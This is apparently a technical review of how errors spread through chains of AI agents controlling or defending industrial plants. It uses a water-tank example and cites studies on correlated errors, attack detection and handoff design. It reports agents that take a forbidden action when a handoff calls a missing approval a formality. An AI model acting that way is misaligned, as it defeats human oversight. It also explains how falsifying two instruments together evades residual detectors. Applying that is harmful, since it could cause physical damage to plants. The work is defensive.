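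In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) report a test closer to the case of a checker on a chain. They planted 346 wrong figures in text about company accounts and asked several models to find them. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 72.5% of all the errors, but only 39 (46%) of the 84 that DeepSeek-V3.2 had missed. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87% of all the errors and 70% of those 84. These drops are smaller than the one from 80% to 30% in the example above, but anyone who relied on the overall rates would still overestimate the benefit of a second model.

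Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of k models is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. (Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are debatable.)

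More capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between general language models and a different kind of judge model.

Agents that share an input can fail together even if their models have little in common. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, fed factual errors to six kinds of agent team that answered questions requiring several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error reached every agent through the shared input, but by only 2 to 4 points when it reached one agent. The tank's level sensor is also a shared input, so a checker needs its own source, such as the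 drain meter.

Shared errors are hard to measure in operation because nobody has labelled the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial remedy. An engineer gives both agents a statement and its opposite separately, such as "the tank is leaking" and "the tank is not leaking". If both agents accept both statements, they share an error, whether or not the tank is leaking. In their tests on text answers, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors after correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't reveal the rest, because two agents that are consistently wrong about a leak will accept one statement and reject the other.

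### How a wrong number becomes a conclusion

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar traced errors through a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a narrative, and a reviewer checked the narrative for consistency. Each agent saw only the text from the agent before it. Singh and Pawar changed figures immediately after the first stage, usually by 15% to 40%, and then tried to detect the errors in each stage's output.

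| Output examined | Errors found by GPT-4o, without the source | Errors found by a program comparing figures with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first handoff, where the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones. In one of the paper's examples, the input gives Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the text. The tank's 45% reading similarly turns from a measurement into a leak rate, and then into a reason for storing more water.

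Singh and Pawar describe the process as a Markov model, in which the chance of each step depends only on the current state. The four states are a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative claim and an invisible error. To estimate the chance that an error escapes at each handoff, they reran the agent chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a gate after each of the first three agents. Each gate was a fixed program that compared figures with reference values and passed corrections on. Errors escaped the first gate 24.6% of the time, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%.

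The model multiplies these rates to predict that 10.6% of errors survive, but according to the paper's totals, 23.1% escaped every gate. The first gate alone caught 75.4% and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later gates mostly caught errors that the first had already flagged. The correlation problem therefore also arises between fixed programs. A smaller share of errors, 16.2%, remained in the final report, presumably because some wrong figures dropped out of the text without any gate catching them.

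Without gates, 60.7% of the errors survived, and with a single check at the end, 58.4% did. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the comparison is unfair to the late check, which could flag an error but not correct it. The last check in a control chain can block a command, which is much more useful. The stronger argument for checking early is that GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% to 50.9%.

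For the tank, the best place for a gate is between sensing and detection. At that point the error is still a 15-point fall in one second, and a line of code can compare it with what the pump can remove. The gate should also pass on a corrected value where it can. In 87 of the 266 cases where Singh and Pawar's gates intervened, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent failed to use the correct one. The same failure in a control chain could leave it with no level estimate, which would be a new problem.

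### Why some chains correct themselves

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors became less common along the chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims, and defined an amplification factor:

A = score of the last agent's answer / score of the first agent's answer

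A factor below 1 means the chain reduced the problem. The factor was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three. With three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

Part of that fall probably comes from the choice of models. Each model's reported average matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third in the main runs. Llama's output might contain fewer unsupported claims wherever it is placed. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.33 to 0.34. GPT-5.3 scored roughly 0.42 when it went first, so some of the fall seems to come from the chain.

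They also tracked what happened to individual claims between one agent and the next:

| Outcome | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still false | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Deletion lowers the hallucination score but can also remove useful facts. Factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, and a single agent scored 0.792. The tank's filtering agent made the worst mistake of this kind when it removed a true reading that conflicted with a false diagnosis.

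This study and Singh and Pawar's suggest opposite conclusions, most likely because their later agents could see different information. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They built a four-stage chain to solve 120 mathematical word problems, put a wrong result into the first stage, and varied how many later stages could see the original problem. They used four small open models with extended reasoning switched off.

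When no later stage received the original problem statement, the chain running on Qwen3-14B kept only 37% of the accuracy it had without the fault. Including the statement in just the next stage's prompt raised that to 76%, and including it in more stages' prompts brought no further gain. Replacing its words with blanks removed most of the benefit, so the benefit came mostly from the content rather than the length of the prompt. Passing along all the earlier messages instead was not as effective, because those messages contained the fault.

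Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent that reviews the work of the others. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. An inspector that could not see the problem changed no answers on the two Qwen models. When the chain had no fault, it was worse than having no inspector on the other two models, lowering accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama-3.1-8B.

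In a plant, the timestamped raw readings are the equivalent of the original problem. Access to them probably matters even more there than in Jamshidi and colleagues' study, because a model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis from its training, but not a false statement about how full a particular tank is.

### Faults that die out and faults that spread

The type of fault matters too. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) put a single error into the first stage of arithmetic chains with three to seven stages, each working from the previous stage's result. They tried five types of fault and counted how many later stages each one corrupted. In a separate test on shorter chains, they measured how often the final answer was still right, then repeated the test with the same sums presented as a loan application.

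| Fault | Right answers, arithmetic | Right answers, loan version | Later stages corrupted in a seven-stage chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 3.7 |
| Wrong information enters the working text | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Two agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% | 5 |

The failed tool did no harm in the arithmetic version because the model detected the failure and did the calculation itself. The last three faults gave the model a plausible value, which it used, and they corrupted every later stage that could be affected, however long the chain was. Excluding the failed tool, the faults corrupted an average of 0.9 stages in three-stage chains and 4.7 in seven-stage chains.

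That growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because one Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent simulated all the stages and each calculation needed the previous result, so a wrong value was almost certain to spread. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test's design partly caused the growth. The contrast between types of fault is more informative, and it largely held when they repeated the shorter test with a weaker and a stronger Claude model.

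Retrying did not repair the faults that spread. The bad input was still there, so the model repeated the error and took longer. Chen and colleagues then let the model correct errors itself. It recovered in 67% of runs when given the right value from the previous stage, and in 8% without it. As in Bu and colleagues' experiment, access to correct information helped more than another attempt.

When a sensor goes dead, the missing signal is obvious and the chain can switch to another source, as it can with a failed tool. A sensor that reads 15 points low is harder to notice because every later stage receives a plausible number. Engineers tracing possible failures on paper should spend most of their effort on faults like the low reading.

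### What physical feedback changes

These experiments used text and arithmetic rather than a physical process, often with small or older models, so a designer can't apply the 24.6% escape rate or the 0.64 amplification factor to a plant. The mechanisms seem more likely to carry over, since a control chain also turns measurements into conclusions and can hide the source from later stages. The largest difference is that a wrong command to a valve changes the next measurement, whereas a wrong sentence about Boeing's costs doesn't change the company's accounts.

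Sometimes that change exposes the error. With the tank's inlet fully open, 10 litres a second flow in. If the pump removed 5 and a leak removed another 5, as the chain had diagnosed, the level could not rise. But there is no leak, so the reading climbs by 3 points a minute at first and stands at about 60% when the sensing agent makes its next report. The true level is then about 75%, well below the trip level. If the chain had recorded "the reading will stay at or below 45%" before opening the valve, this report would show that its diagnosis was wrong.

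The same feedback can also make the error worse. Without a written prediction, a rising level looks like proof that the extra water is working. The chain may record the leak as dealt with, and its next run starts with the leak in the tank's history. Meanwhile, the controller keeps adding water to reach 78%.

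## Detecting attacks and filtering measurements

Every later stage gets its information about the plant from two early stages, the detector and the filter. The detector flags abnormal readings, and the filter determines what value to pass on for each one.

### How a detector flags a reading

A typical detector uses a model of normal operation to predict what each reading should be. It raises an alarm when the residual, the gap between the reading and the prediction, exceeds a threshold.

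For the tank, the model is one line of arithmetic:

predicted level = last reading + (inflow − outflow) × seconds / 100

Suppose a detector predicts each sensor reading from the previous one and checks the difference every 100 seconds, with an alarm threshold of 2 percentage points that ordinary noise rarely exceeds. A 15-point error triggers the alarm at the next check. A sensor that drifts low by one point every 100 seconds never triggers it, because each prediction starts from a reading that already includes the earlier drift.

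A cumulative sum solves this. The detector keeps a running total S and updates it at each check:

S = max(0, S + |residual| − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance for noise. The drift adds 0.5 to S each time, so S reaches 2 in under seven minutes. Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) tested detectors on simulated local power networks in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*. The detectors flagged small attacks on a few measurements in only 4% to 11% of individual time steps, but with a cumulative sum they caught 95% to 97% of the sustained attacks.

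Because a chemical plant has too many interacting measurements for one equation, Vyas and Mercangöz had OperAItor learn how 42 signals move together in simulated normal operation. For each new set of readings z, the software finds the closest match ẑ that fits those patterns and computes the score Q = ‖z − ẑ‖². A second score, T², measures how far the plant has moved along those patterns. The detector confirms a fault when either score stays above its threshold for three consecutive samples, taken 30 seconds apart. Confirmation took one to two minutes for a failed pump, a loss of cooling and a biased pressure sensor, and 8.5 minutes for a hydrogen vent that gradually lost capacity.

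Language models have a mixed record as detectors. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf model classified traffic in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, about as well as detectors trained for that task. It recommends using the model to sort alerts under human review.

Ku, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Threat Identification for the BACnet Protocol Using Large Language Models*, found a small language model nearly useless on its own for building-control traffic. In one example, it read a command that overwrote a valve's setting as a routine status report. Giving it the protocol's documentation corrected that mistake. The full system also had physical rules, such as a limit on how fast water can change temperature, and reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false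 alarms, with 1 as the best) of 0.96. Without the physical rules, the score was 0.83. (The reported accuracies, such as 95.12% and 65.85%, are all multiples of 1/41, so the tests may have covered only a few dozen time windows.)

Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, applied fixed rules first and consulted a language model only when no rule matched. On recorded data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a working test plant, the combination caught four attacks without a false alarm, while a simple statistical detector missed three of them and raised 273 false alarms. Swapping the language model for another did not change the results, so they probably came mostly from the rules. But the researchers had tuned those rules to the same four attacks. SWaT logs one record a second, so the main test covered about 23 minutes and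 a longer stability check less than three hours.

### What a filter does with a suspect reading

A filter can drop a suspect reading, correct it or give it less weight. One formula covers dropping and down-weighting:

estimate = prediction + g × (reading − prediction)

The filter uses only the sensor reading when g = 1 and only the prediction when g = 0.

Down-weighting a faulty sensor delays the error but does not remove it. If the tank's true level is 60% and the sensor keeps reading 45%, the first estimate with g = 0.2 is 57%, which is still close to the true level. Each new prediction starts from the last estimate, so after ten readings the estimate has fallen to 46.6%.

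Ignoring the sensor works for longer, provided the flow meters are accurate. If one of them is wrong by 1%, or 0.05 litres a second, the estimate drifts by 1.8 points an hour. Adding 15 points back to the reading works until the offset changes.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) compared these approaches on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The cart had a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor, and the attacks added false offsets to one or more of them. In the longer attacks, the pole fell in every run that used down-weighting and in every run that ignored all the sensors. The paper's own method, which estimated which sensor was compromised and disabled only that one, failed much less often. Ignoring the sensors for a while is less dangerous in the tank, because a tank fills over minutes and a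 pole falls within seconds, but keeping the healthy sensors should still be better.

The method can also test a sensor by moving a control slightly and checking how the readings respond. On the tank, opening the valve from 50% to 60% for 100 seconds should raise the reading by one point. This test would expose a frozen signal or a replayed recording, but not a constant 15-point offset, because the false reading would also rise by one point.

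### False data that fits the plant model

A false data injection attack alters measurements so that the controller acts on a wrong estimate of the plant's state. In its stealthy form, the false values agree with the plant model, so a residual test cannot detect them.

The mathematics is simplest for a power grid. Engineers model the measurements as z = Hx + noise, where x is the state of the grid and the matrix H describes how each measurement depends on it. They compute a best estimate x̂, and the residual is z − Hx̂. An attacker who knows H can choose any false change a in the state and add Ha to the measurements. The estimate then moves to x̂ + a, and the new residual is

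(z + Ha) − H(x̂ + a) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack, so no choice of threshold will help.

To avoid detection on the tank, the attacker has to falsify two instruments together. Suppose the attacker makes the outflow meter read 6 litres a second when the pump draws 5, and lowers the level reading by a further percentage point every 100 seconds. The controller opens the inlet to 6 litres a second to hold the reading at 60%. Inflow equals reported outflow and the reported level is steady, so the residual is zero and a cumulative sum of residuals doesn't detect the attack either. The tank actually gains a litre a second and reaches the 90% trip level in 50 minutes.

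The pump's speed reading would reveal the attack if the attacker could not alter it, and so would a meter further down the pipe. Another defence is to change the plant so that the attacker's model of it becomes outdated. Peivand and Nosratabadi had their agents vary the electrical properties of power lines, which changes H, and they report catching at least 95% of sustained stealthy attacks. Few process plants can change their physical properties on demand, so an independent measurement is usually more practical.

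### Four failures and their physical results

| Failure | Example in the tank | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses an attack | False level and outflow readings agree with each other | The tank fills to the trip in 50 minutes |
| A false alarm triggers a harmful response | Noise sets off the alarm, and the chain shuts the inlet | The pump empties the tank in 20 minutes |
| The filter discards a true warning | The inlet valve jams fully open, and the filter treats the rising level as noise | The tank fills to the trip in 10 minutes, with no alarm first if the alarm uses filtered values |
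| The chain confuses a fault with an attack | The sensor drifts low, and the chain disconnects the controller from the network to shut out an intruder | The controller keeps filling to hold the false reading, and the operator can no longer change the setpoint remotely |

The chain can also misclassify an attack as a sensor fault. If it labels falsified readings as drift, a technician replaces a healthy sensor while the intruder keeps access and can falsify the new sensor's readings too.

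Adjusting the threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms. Peivand and Nosratabadi trained agents with a penalty for every false alarm, and the agents learned to tolerate small attacks. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error and how often attacks happen.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one time window in 10,000 contains an attack. The detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal windows. Over 10,000 windows it produces 0.99 true alarms on average, and about 100 false ones from the 9,999 normal windows. The general formula is

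P(attack given an alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of windows with an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it gives 0.98%, so about one alarm in 100 is real.

With 30-second windows, this detector raises about 29 false alarms a day. An agent with permission to isolate equipment on every alarm would therefore disconnect part of a healthy plant 29 times a day. And one attack in 10,000 windows means two attacks a week, which is far more than most plants should expect. With one attack a year, only about one alarm in 10,600 would be real. (That rate may rise as AI makes industrial systems easier to attack, a concern that Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, discusses.)

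Isolating a unit after an alarm is worthwhile only if the expected damage it prevents exceeds the expected cost of a needless isolation. If an alarm has a 0.98% chance of being real, isolation would have to prevent about 100 times as much damage in a real attack as a needless isolation costs. Few attacks would do that much damage if the unit takes a day to restart.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% increases the share of alarms caused by real attacks only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 9%.

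Requiring a second detector to confirm each alarm helps more, but only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If two detectors of this quality made errors independently, 49.5% of the alarms raised by both would be real. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models' text answers, only 3.7% would be real.

A chain can also replace the yes-or-no alarm with a probability of attack that it updates as evidence arrives. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of its probability during an attack to its probability in normal operation. For the alarm above, that ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99, which raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 101. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would make the odds about even.

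Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, tested this idea on an emulated network that controls two water tanks. Their agent, which is not a language model, reads six counts of network packets every 30 seconds, updates its estimate of how far an intruder has got, and can reset computers or tank processes. For comparison, they used a simpler rule that weighs probabilities against penalties, set at 10 for a corrupted tank and 3 for resetting one. The rule resets a tank once the probability of corruption exceeds 30%, so a single alarm that is 1% likely to be real would not trigger a reset.

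The agent with the best running estimate performed nearly as well as one that could see the intruder directly. But every test included an attacker, so the tests didn't measure how often the agent would reset a healthy plant. Le and Stadler left operational safety for later work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, also points out that the estimate relies on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender may not have.

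### A chain that defends a plant, and the limits of recorded data

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *L2M-AID*, describe a team of agents that detects attacks and responds to them:

- The network monitoring agent inspects industrial traffic for anomalies.
- The host analysis agent reads computer logs for signs of an intruder.
- The threat intelligence agent adds what is already known about similar attacks.
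- The orchestrator, a language model with extra security training, combines the alerts, judges what the attacker is trying to do and chooses a response.
- The mitigation agent carries out responses from a pre-approved list of reversible steps.

The orchestrator also turns its assessment into a numerical summary and sends it to all the other agents. The agents then learn to act together through reinforcement learning, with a reward that weights process stability twice as heavily as security. The shared summary helps the agents coordinate, but a mistake in it would reach all of them at once.

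The table shows the results on SWaT, which includes 36 attacks over four days. The last column applies the base-rate formula to each system's rates, assuming one attack in 10,000 windows.

| System | Attacks detected | False alarms | Average response time | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snort, which matches known attack signatures | 41.7% | 0.1% | – | 4.0% |
| Neural-network anomaly detector | 88.9% | 5.6% | – | 0.16% |
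| Single learned agent | 91.2% | 3.1% | 125.4 seconds | 0.29% |
| L2M-AID | 97.2% | 0.9% | 28.6 seconds | 1.1% |

L2M-AID is the best detector of the four, but about 99 in 100 of its alarms would be false at this attack rate. Although Snort misses more than half of the attacks, its alarms would be nearly four times as likely to be real. The problem is easy to overlook in the test data because attacks are so common there. Of the SWaT records Kampourakis and colleagues used, they counted 12.1% as attacks, and at that rate about 94% of L2M-AID's alarms would be real.

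The language model does seem to help. On a second, synthetic dataset, removing the model's summary lowered detection from 94.5% to 86.3% and raised false alarms from 1.8% to 4.9%.

The evidence about the agents' responses is much weaker. Xu and colleagues replayed recorded data and compared the agents' actions with labels marking when attacks took place, so the actions couldn't change the data. If an agent shuts the tank's inlet two minutes into a recording, the recorded level stays at 60%, although the real tank would be emptying. Replay can test whether a chain notices an attack in time, but not whether the response stops the attack, harms the process or leads the attacker to try something else.

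This matters for the paper's main example, in which the orchestrator orders a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs control loops, to be isolated from the network. According to the paper, this prevented an overflow. But isolating a controller may also cut off measurements that its loops need and leave operators unable to monitor the equipment. L2M-AID also scored highest on an index of process stability. The physical readings in a recording are the same whichever system is defending, so the index can reflect only how quickly each system responded or an assumption about how the plant would have reacted.

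In the microgrid simulation by Peivand and Nosratabadi, the plant does react. Their agents could disconnect a local network from its neighbours. Of the 4,649 disconnections in the larger test system, 77.8% coincided with a real attack and about 1,030 did not. At each step without an attack, the simulation had a 45% chance of starting one, so even randomly timed disconnections would have coincided with an attack at least 45% of the time. Where attacks are rare, the share of disconnections that coincide with one would presumably be far lower.

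### Ranking the possible causes

Once the detector finds something abnormal, the chain has to work out the cause. Vyas and Mercangöz tested three ways of doing this on OperAItor's 20 fault scenarios, at the moment the detector first confirmed a problem. Each method ranked the possible faults from a catalogue.

| Method | True fault ranked first | True fault in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
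| GPT-5 nano | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With only 20 scenarios, the difference between 14 and 15 is not meaningful, and even 18 could be partly luck. Half of the scenarios contained two or three faults, and naming any one of them counted as a success. The gap between the two columns is more useful to a designer, because a chain that passed on only the top diagnosis would have lost the true fault in two to six scenarios, while one that passed on the top three would have kept it in all 20.

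The usual mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted hydrogen vent and a biased pressure sensor. Confusing these two is dangerous because the chain should act on the pressure reading if the vent is restricted but not if the sensor is biased.

The catalogue also limits the result because it contains faults in sensors, actuators, equipment and the process, but no attacks. If an attacker falsified the pressure reading, the attack would appear, at best, as a biased sensor. A catalogue for a real chain needs entries for falsified data and for "none of these".

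### What to pass on, and when to act

In OperAItor, the language model that diagnoses faults has to list the evidence for and against each hypothesis, along with checks that an operator could use to tell them apart. For a level reading that falls 15 points in one second, while the basin's drain meter reads zero, a good diagnosis might look like this:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | Next check |
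|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The fall took one second | None so far | Read the gauge on the tank |
| Falsified reading | The fall took one second | No other sign of an intruder | Compare the sensor's own display with the value in the controller |
| Leak | The level reading fell | No leak removes 1,500 litres in a second, and the drain meter reads zero | Look in the basin |

Later stages can then choose an action that is acceptable under every plausible cause, such as holding the valve in place while someone reads the gauge. A message that said only "sensor fault" would hide the possibility of an intruder.

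The filter should store its estimate next to the raw reading, with a time stamp and a reason for the change, and never overwrite the original. Andersson and Dán's software keeps a short history of measurements, so when it flags a sensor as compromised, it can go back and recompute the state without that sensor. A chain that had saved only filtered values could not make this correction.

Filtered values should never reach the safety instrumented system. If the inlet valve jams open and the filter's output stays at 60%, the tank's independent switch still detects the water at 90% and trips a separate shut-off valve. An interlock that used the filtered level would not act, and the tank would overflow after about 13 minutes. The alarms need similar protection, because an operator who gets no warning can't intervene before the trip.

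A single alarm should lead only to steps that do little harm if it is false. The chain can save the data, notify the operator and stop making its own setpoint changes. Isolating equipment should require evidence from a separate source, such as a physical measurement that contradicts the readings, together with a log entry showing an unauthorised login. An action should not be exempt just because it is called reversible. An agent can reopen a tank's inlet in a second, but it can't put back the water that a pump removed while the inlet was closed.

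## Designing the messages between agents

A detector can rank the likely causes and a filter can keep the raw reading, but later stages benefit only if the handoff includes that information. A language model that chooses its own wording will usually write a message that reads well, but it may leave out details the next agent needs to question that message.

### What free text leaves out

Take the slipped level sensor again, which reads 45% while the tank is 60% full. A detection agent that writes freely might send this:

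> Level has dropped sharply to 45, probably because of a leak. Suggest building up a reserve.

The 45 has no unit, and "sharply" leaves out that the fall took one second, which is evidence against a leak. The message doesn't name the instrument, so the next agent can't tell that everything in it depends on one sensor. Only the word "probably" expresses doubt, and the next summary may well drop it.

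*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of this kind. Models summarised 36 short workplace exchanges for another agent, and a judge model scored how well the summaries preserved each item, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact).

| Item | GPT-5-mini, ordinary summary | GPT-5-mini, 25 words | DeepSeek-R1-32B, ordinary summary | DeepSeek-R1-32B, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
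| Facts needed for the task | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Doubts, such as "not confirmed" | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Attributions, such as "Alex told me this privately" | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The exact scores are rough because the exchanges contained only 14 doubts and 10 attributions, and the study was about privacy and did not test units or measurement times. Plant designers should still worry about the pattern, because messages written under a tight word limit kept the facts but often dropped the reasons to doubt them. Later agents seldom restored missing warnings. When a handoff contained a private fact without a warning, only 3 of 40 newly written handoffs added one.

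Vague warnings were not much better than none. GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in 44 of 48 outputs with no warning, in 35 with "use discretion", and in 2 with a statement that the fact was confidential. For the tank, "Treat this reading with caution" would probably do little, whereas "Do not change the setpoint on this reading" gives the next agent a specific instruction to follow.

### A message that keeps its evidence

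A better message about the same event has a fixed set of fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | 45, down from 60 |
| Unit | % of tank capacity (1% = 100 litres) |
| Measured at | 14:02:11 UTC; previous reading 14:02:10 |
| Source | Level sensor 1, raw record 88213; no second instrument confirms it |
| Confidence | Low that the true level is 45%, because the pump cannot remove 1,500 litres in a second |
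| Competing explanations | Sensor fault; falsified reading; leak (the drain meter reads zero, which counts against it) |
| Restriction | STOP: no setpoint increase until the shift operator has read the gauge on the tank. Until then, hold the inlet valve at 50% |
| Reading expires | 14:03:11 UTC |

Code should copy the value, unit, time and source from the instrument's record, since a language model can change a number when retyping it. The model only needs to write the explanations. The confidence field should give a reason or a rate measured in testing, because a model can easily write "90% confident" without calculating anything.

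Each message has to include the time of measurement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a minimal message format with an identifier, sender, receiver, message type, text and timestamp, but the timestamp records when the software created the message. In a chain that reports every five minutes, that could be five minutes after the sensor slipped. The format also has no dedicated field for a unit, a confidence or an expiry time, although a designer could add them to its open-ended metadata.

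The expiry time depends on how fast the plant can change. With the pump drawing 5 litres a second and the inlet anywhere from shut to fully open, the level moves by at most 0.05 percentage points a second. If the decision needs the level to within 3 points, then

expiry time = allowed error / fastest credible change = 3 / 0.05 = 60 seconds

A large leak would shorten this. By the same arithmetic, a five-minute-old reading can be off by 15 points even if the sensor is perfectly accurate.

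A restriction must outlast the reading that prompted it and should end only when the operator clears it. It needs its own field in the message because the next agent can receive a warning without treating it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a reviewing agent found that a task lacked a required approval, and varied how the handoff described the problem. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent went ahead with the task.

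With weakened handoffs like this, agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of 128 runs. Restoring four fields (a stop label, the unmet condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative) reduced that rate to zero. When all but one field was restored, agents took the forbidden action only if the stop label was missing, in 7.0% of runs. In a separate comparison, adding only the stop label also reduced the rate to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%. The agents had instructions to treat mere caveats as non-binding, which probably inflated the failures, but a designer can't count on every agent treating a caveat as binding.

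Sun and colleagues also found that telling the last agent to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, even though the handoffs were still defective. Testing only the final actions would have missed the defect, so engineers should inspect the messages as well.

Finally, the reference to the raw record lets a later stage go back to the evidence. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, by contrast, agents pass on only documents with a fixed structure, an engineer approves each one, and the executing agent never sees the original problem specification. This keeps the messages short, but the executing agent cannot recover anything the engineer overlooks. For a plant, the experiments by Bu and colleagues support keeping the source available.

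### How much structure improves accuracy

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) compared loose and structured handoffs in a chain of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. In the structured version, software checked that each output had a consistent format and recorded every stage's answer.

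The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, though one part of the paper lists the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4. All are well behind the models of late 2026. Eight arrangements of these models each took three tests: PythonIO (programming), AGIEval (exam questions) and LogiQA (logic).

Structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons and lowered it in 5, by at most 2.3 percentage points. The average gain was 17.3 points on programming, 4.4 on exam questions and 1.6 on logic. The largest gain came when Claude filled all three roles on the programming test, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%.

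However, most of that gain probably did not come from the handoffs. The table shows each model's error rate as planner and, in brackets, its error rate when it answered alone.

| Model | Programming | Exam questions | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% (0.8%) | 7.4% (7.6%) | 15.2% (15.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% (46.5%) | 13.4% (41.8%) | 22.0% (20.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% (30.7%) | 40.5% (56.3%) | 28.6% (32.5%) |

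Claude's error rate on programming fell from 46.5% to 3.9% when it took the role of planner. Handoffs cannot explain the drop, because the planner works before any take place. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the way the software read Claude's answers. The exam questions provide better evidence that the chain itself helps. GPT-4o planners were right about 60% of the time, and a chain with GPT-4o in all three roles finished at 77%. Gemini, the strongest model, gained little from the chain, with three Gemini agents using structured handoffs beating Gemini alone by at most 1.1 points.

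Barrak also counted how often the later roles corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one:

| Model | Executor corrected | Executor spoiled | Critic corrected | Critic spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These are shares of all questions, not of the mistakes available to correct. The paper describes them as covering all three tests, but they match whole numbers of questions only for the exam test, so they probably describe that one. If so, Claude as executor corrected 79 of 789 answers and spoiled 2. Judging by the planners' error rates, roughly 160 of the plans it received were wrong, so it corrected about half. GPT-4o as executor corrected 12 answers and spoiled 7, although about 140 of the 526 plans it received were wrong.

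For every reviewing role, a designer needs to know how often the reviewer spoils answers and how often the agent it reviews is wrong. If a critic spoils 1.9% of answers and the planner it reviews is wrong only 0.8% of the time, the critic does net harm even if it corrects every one of the planner's errors.

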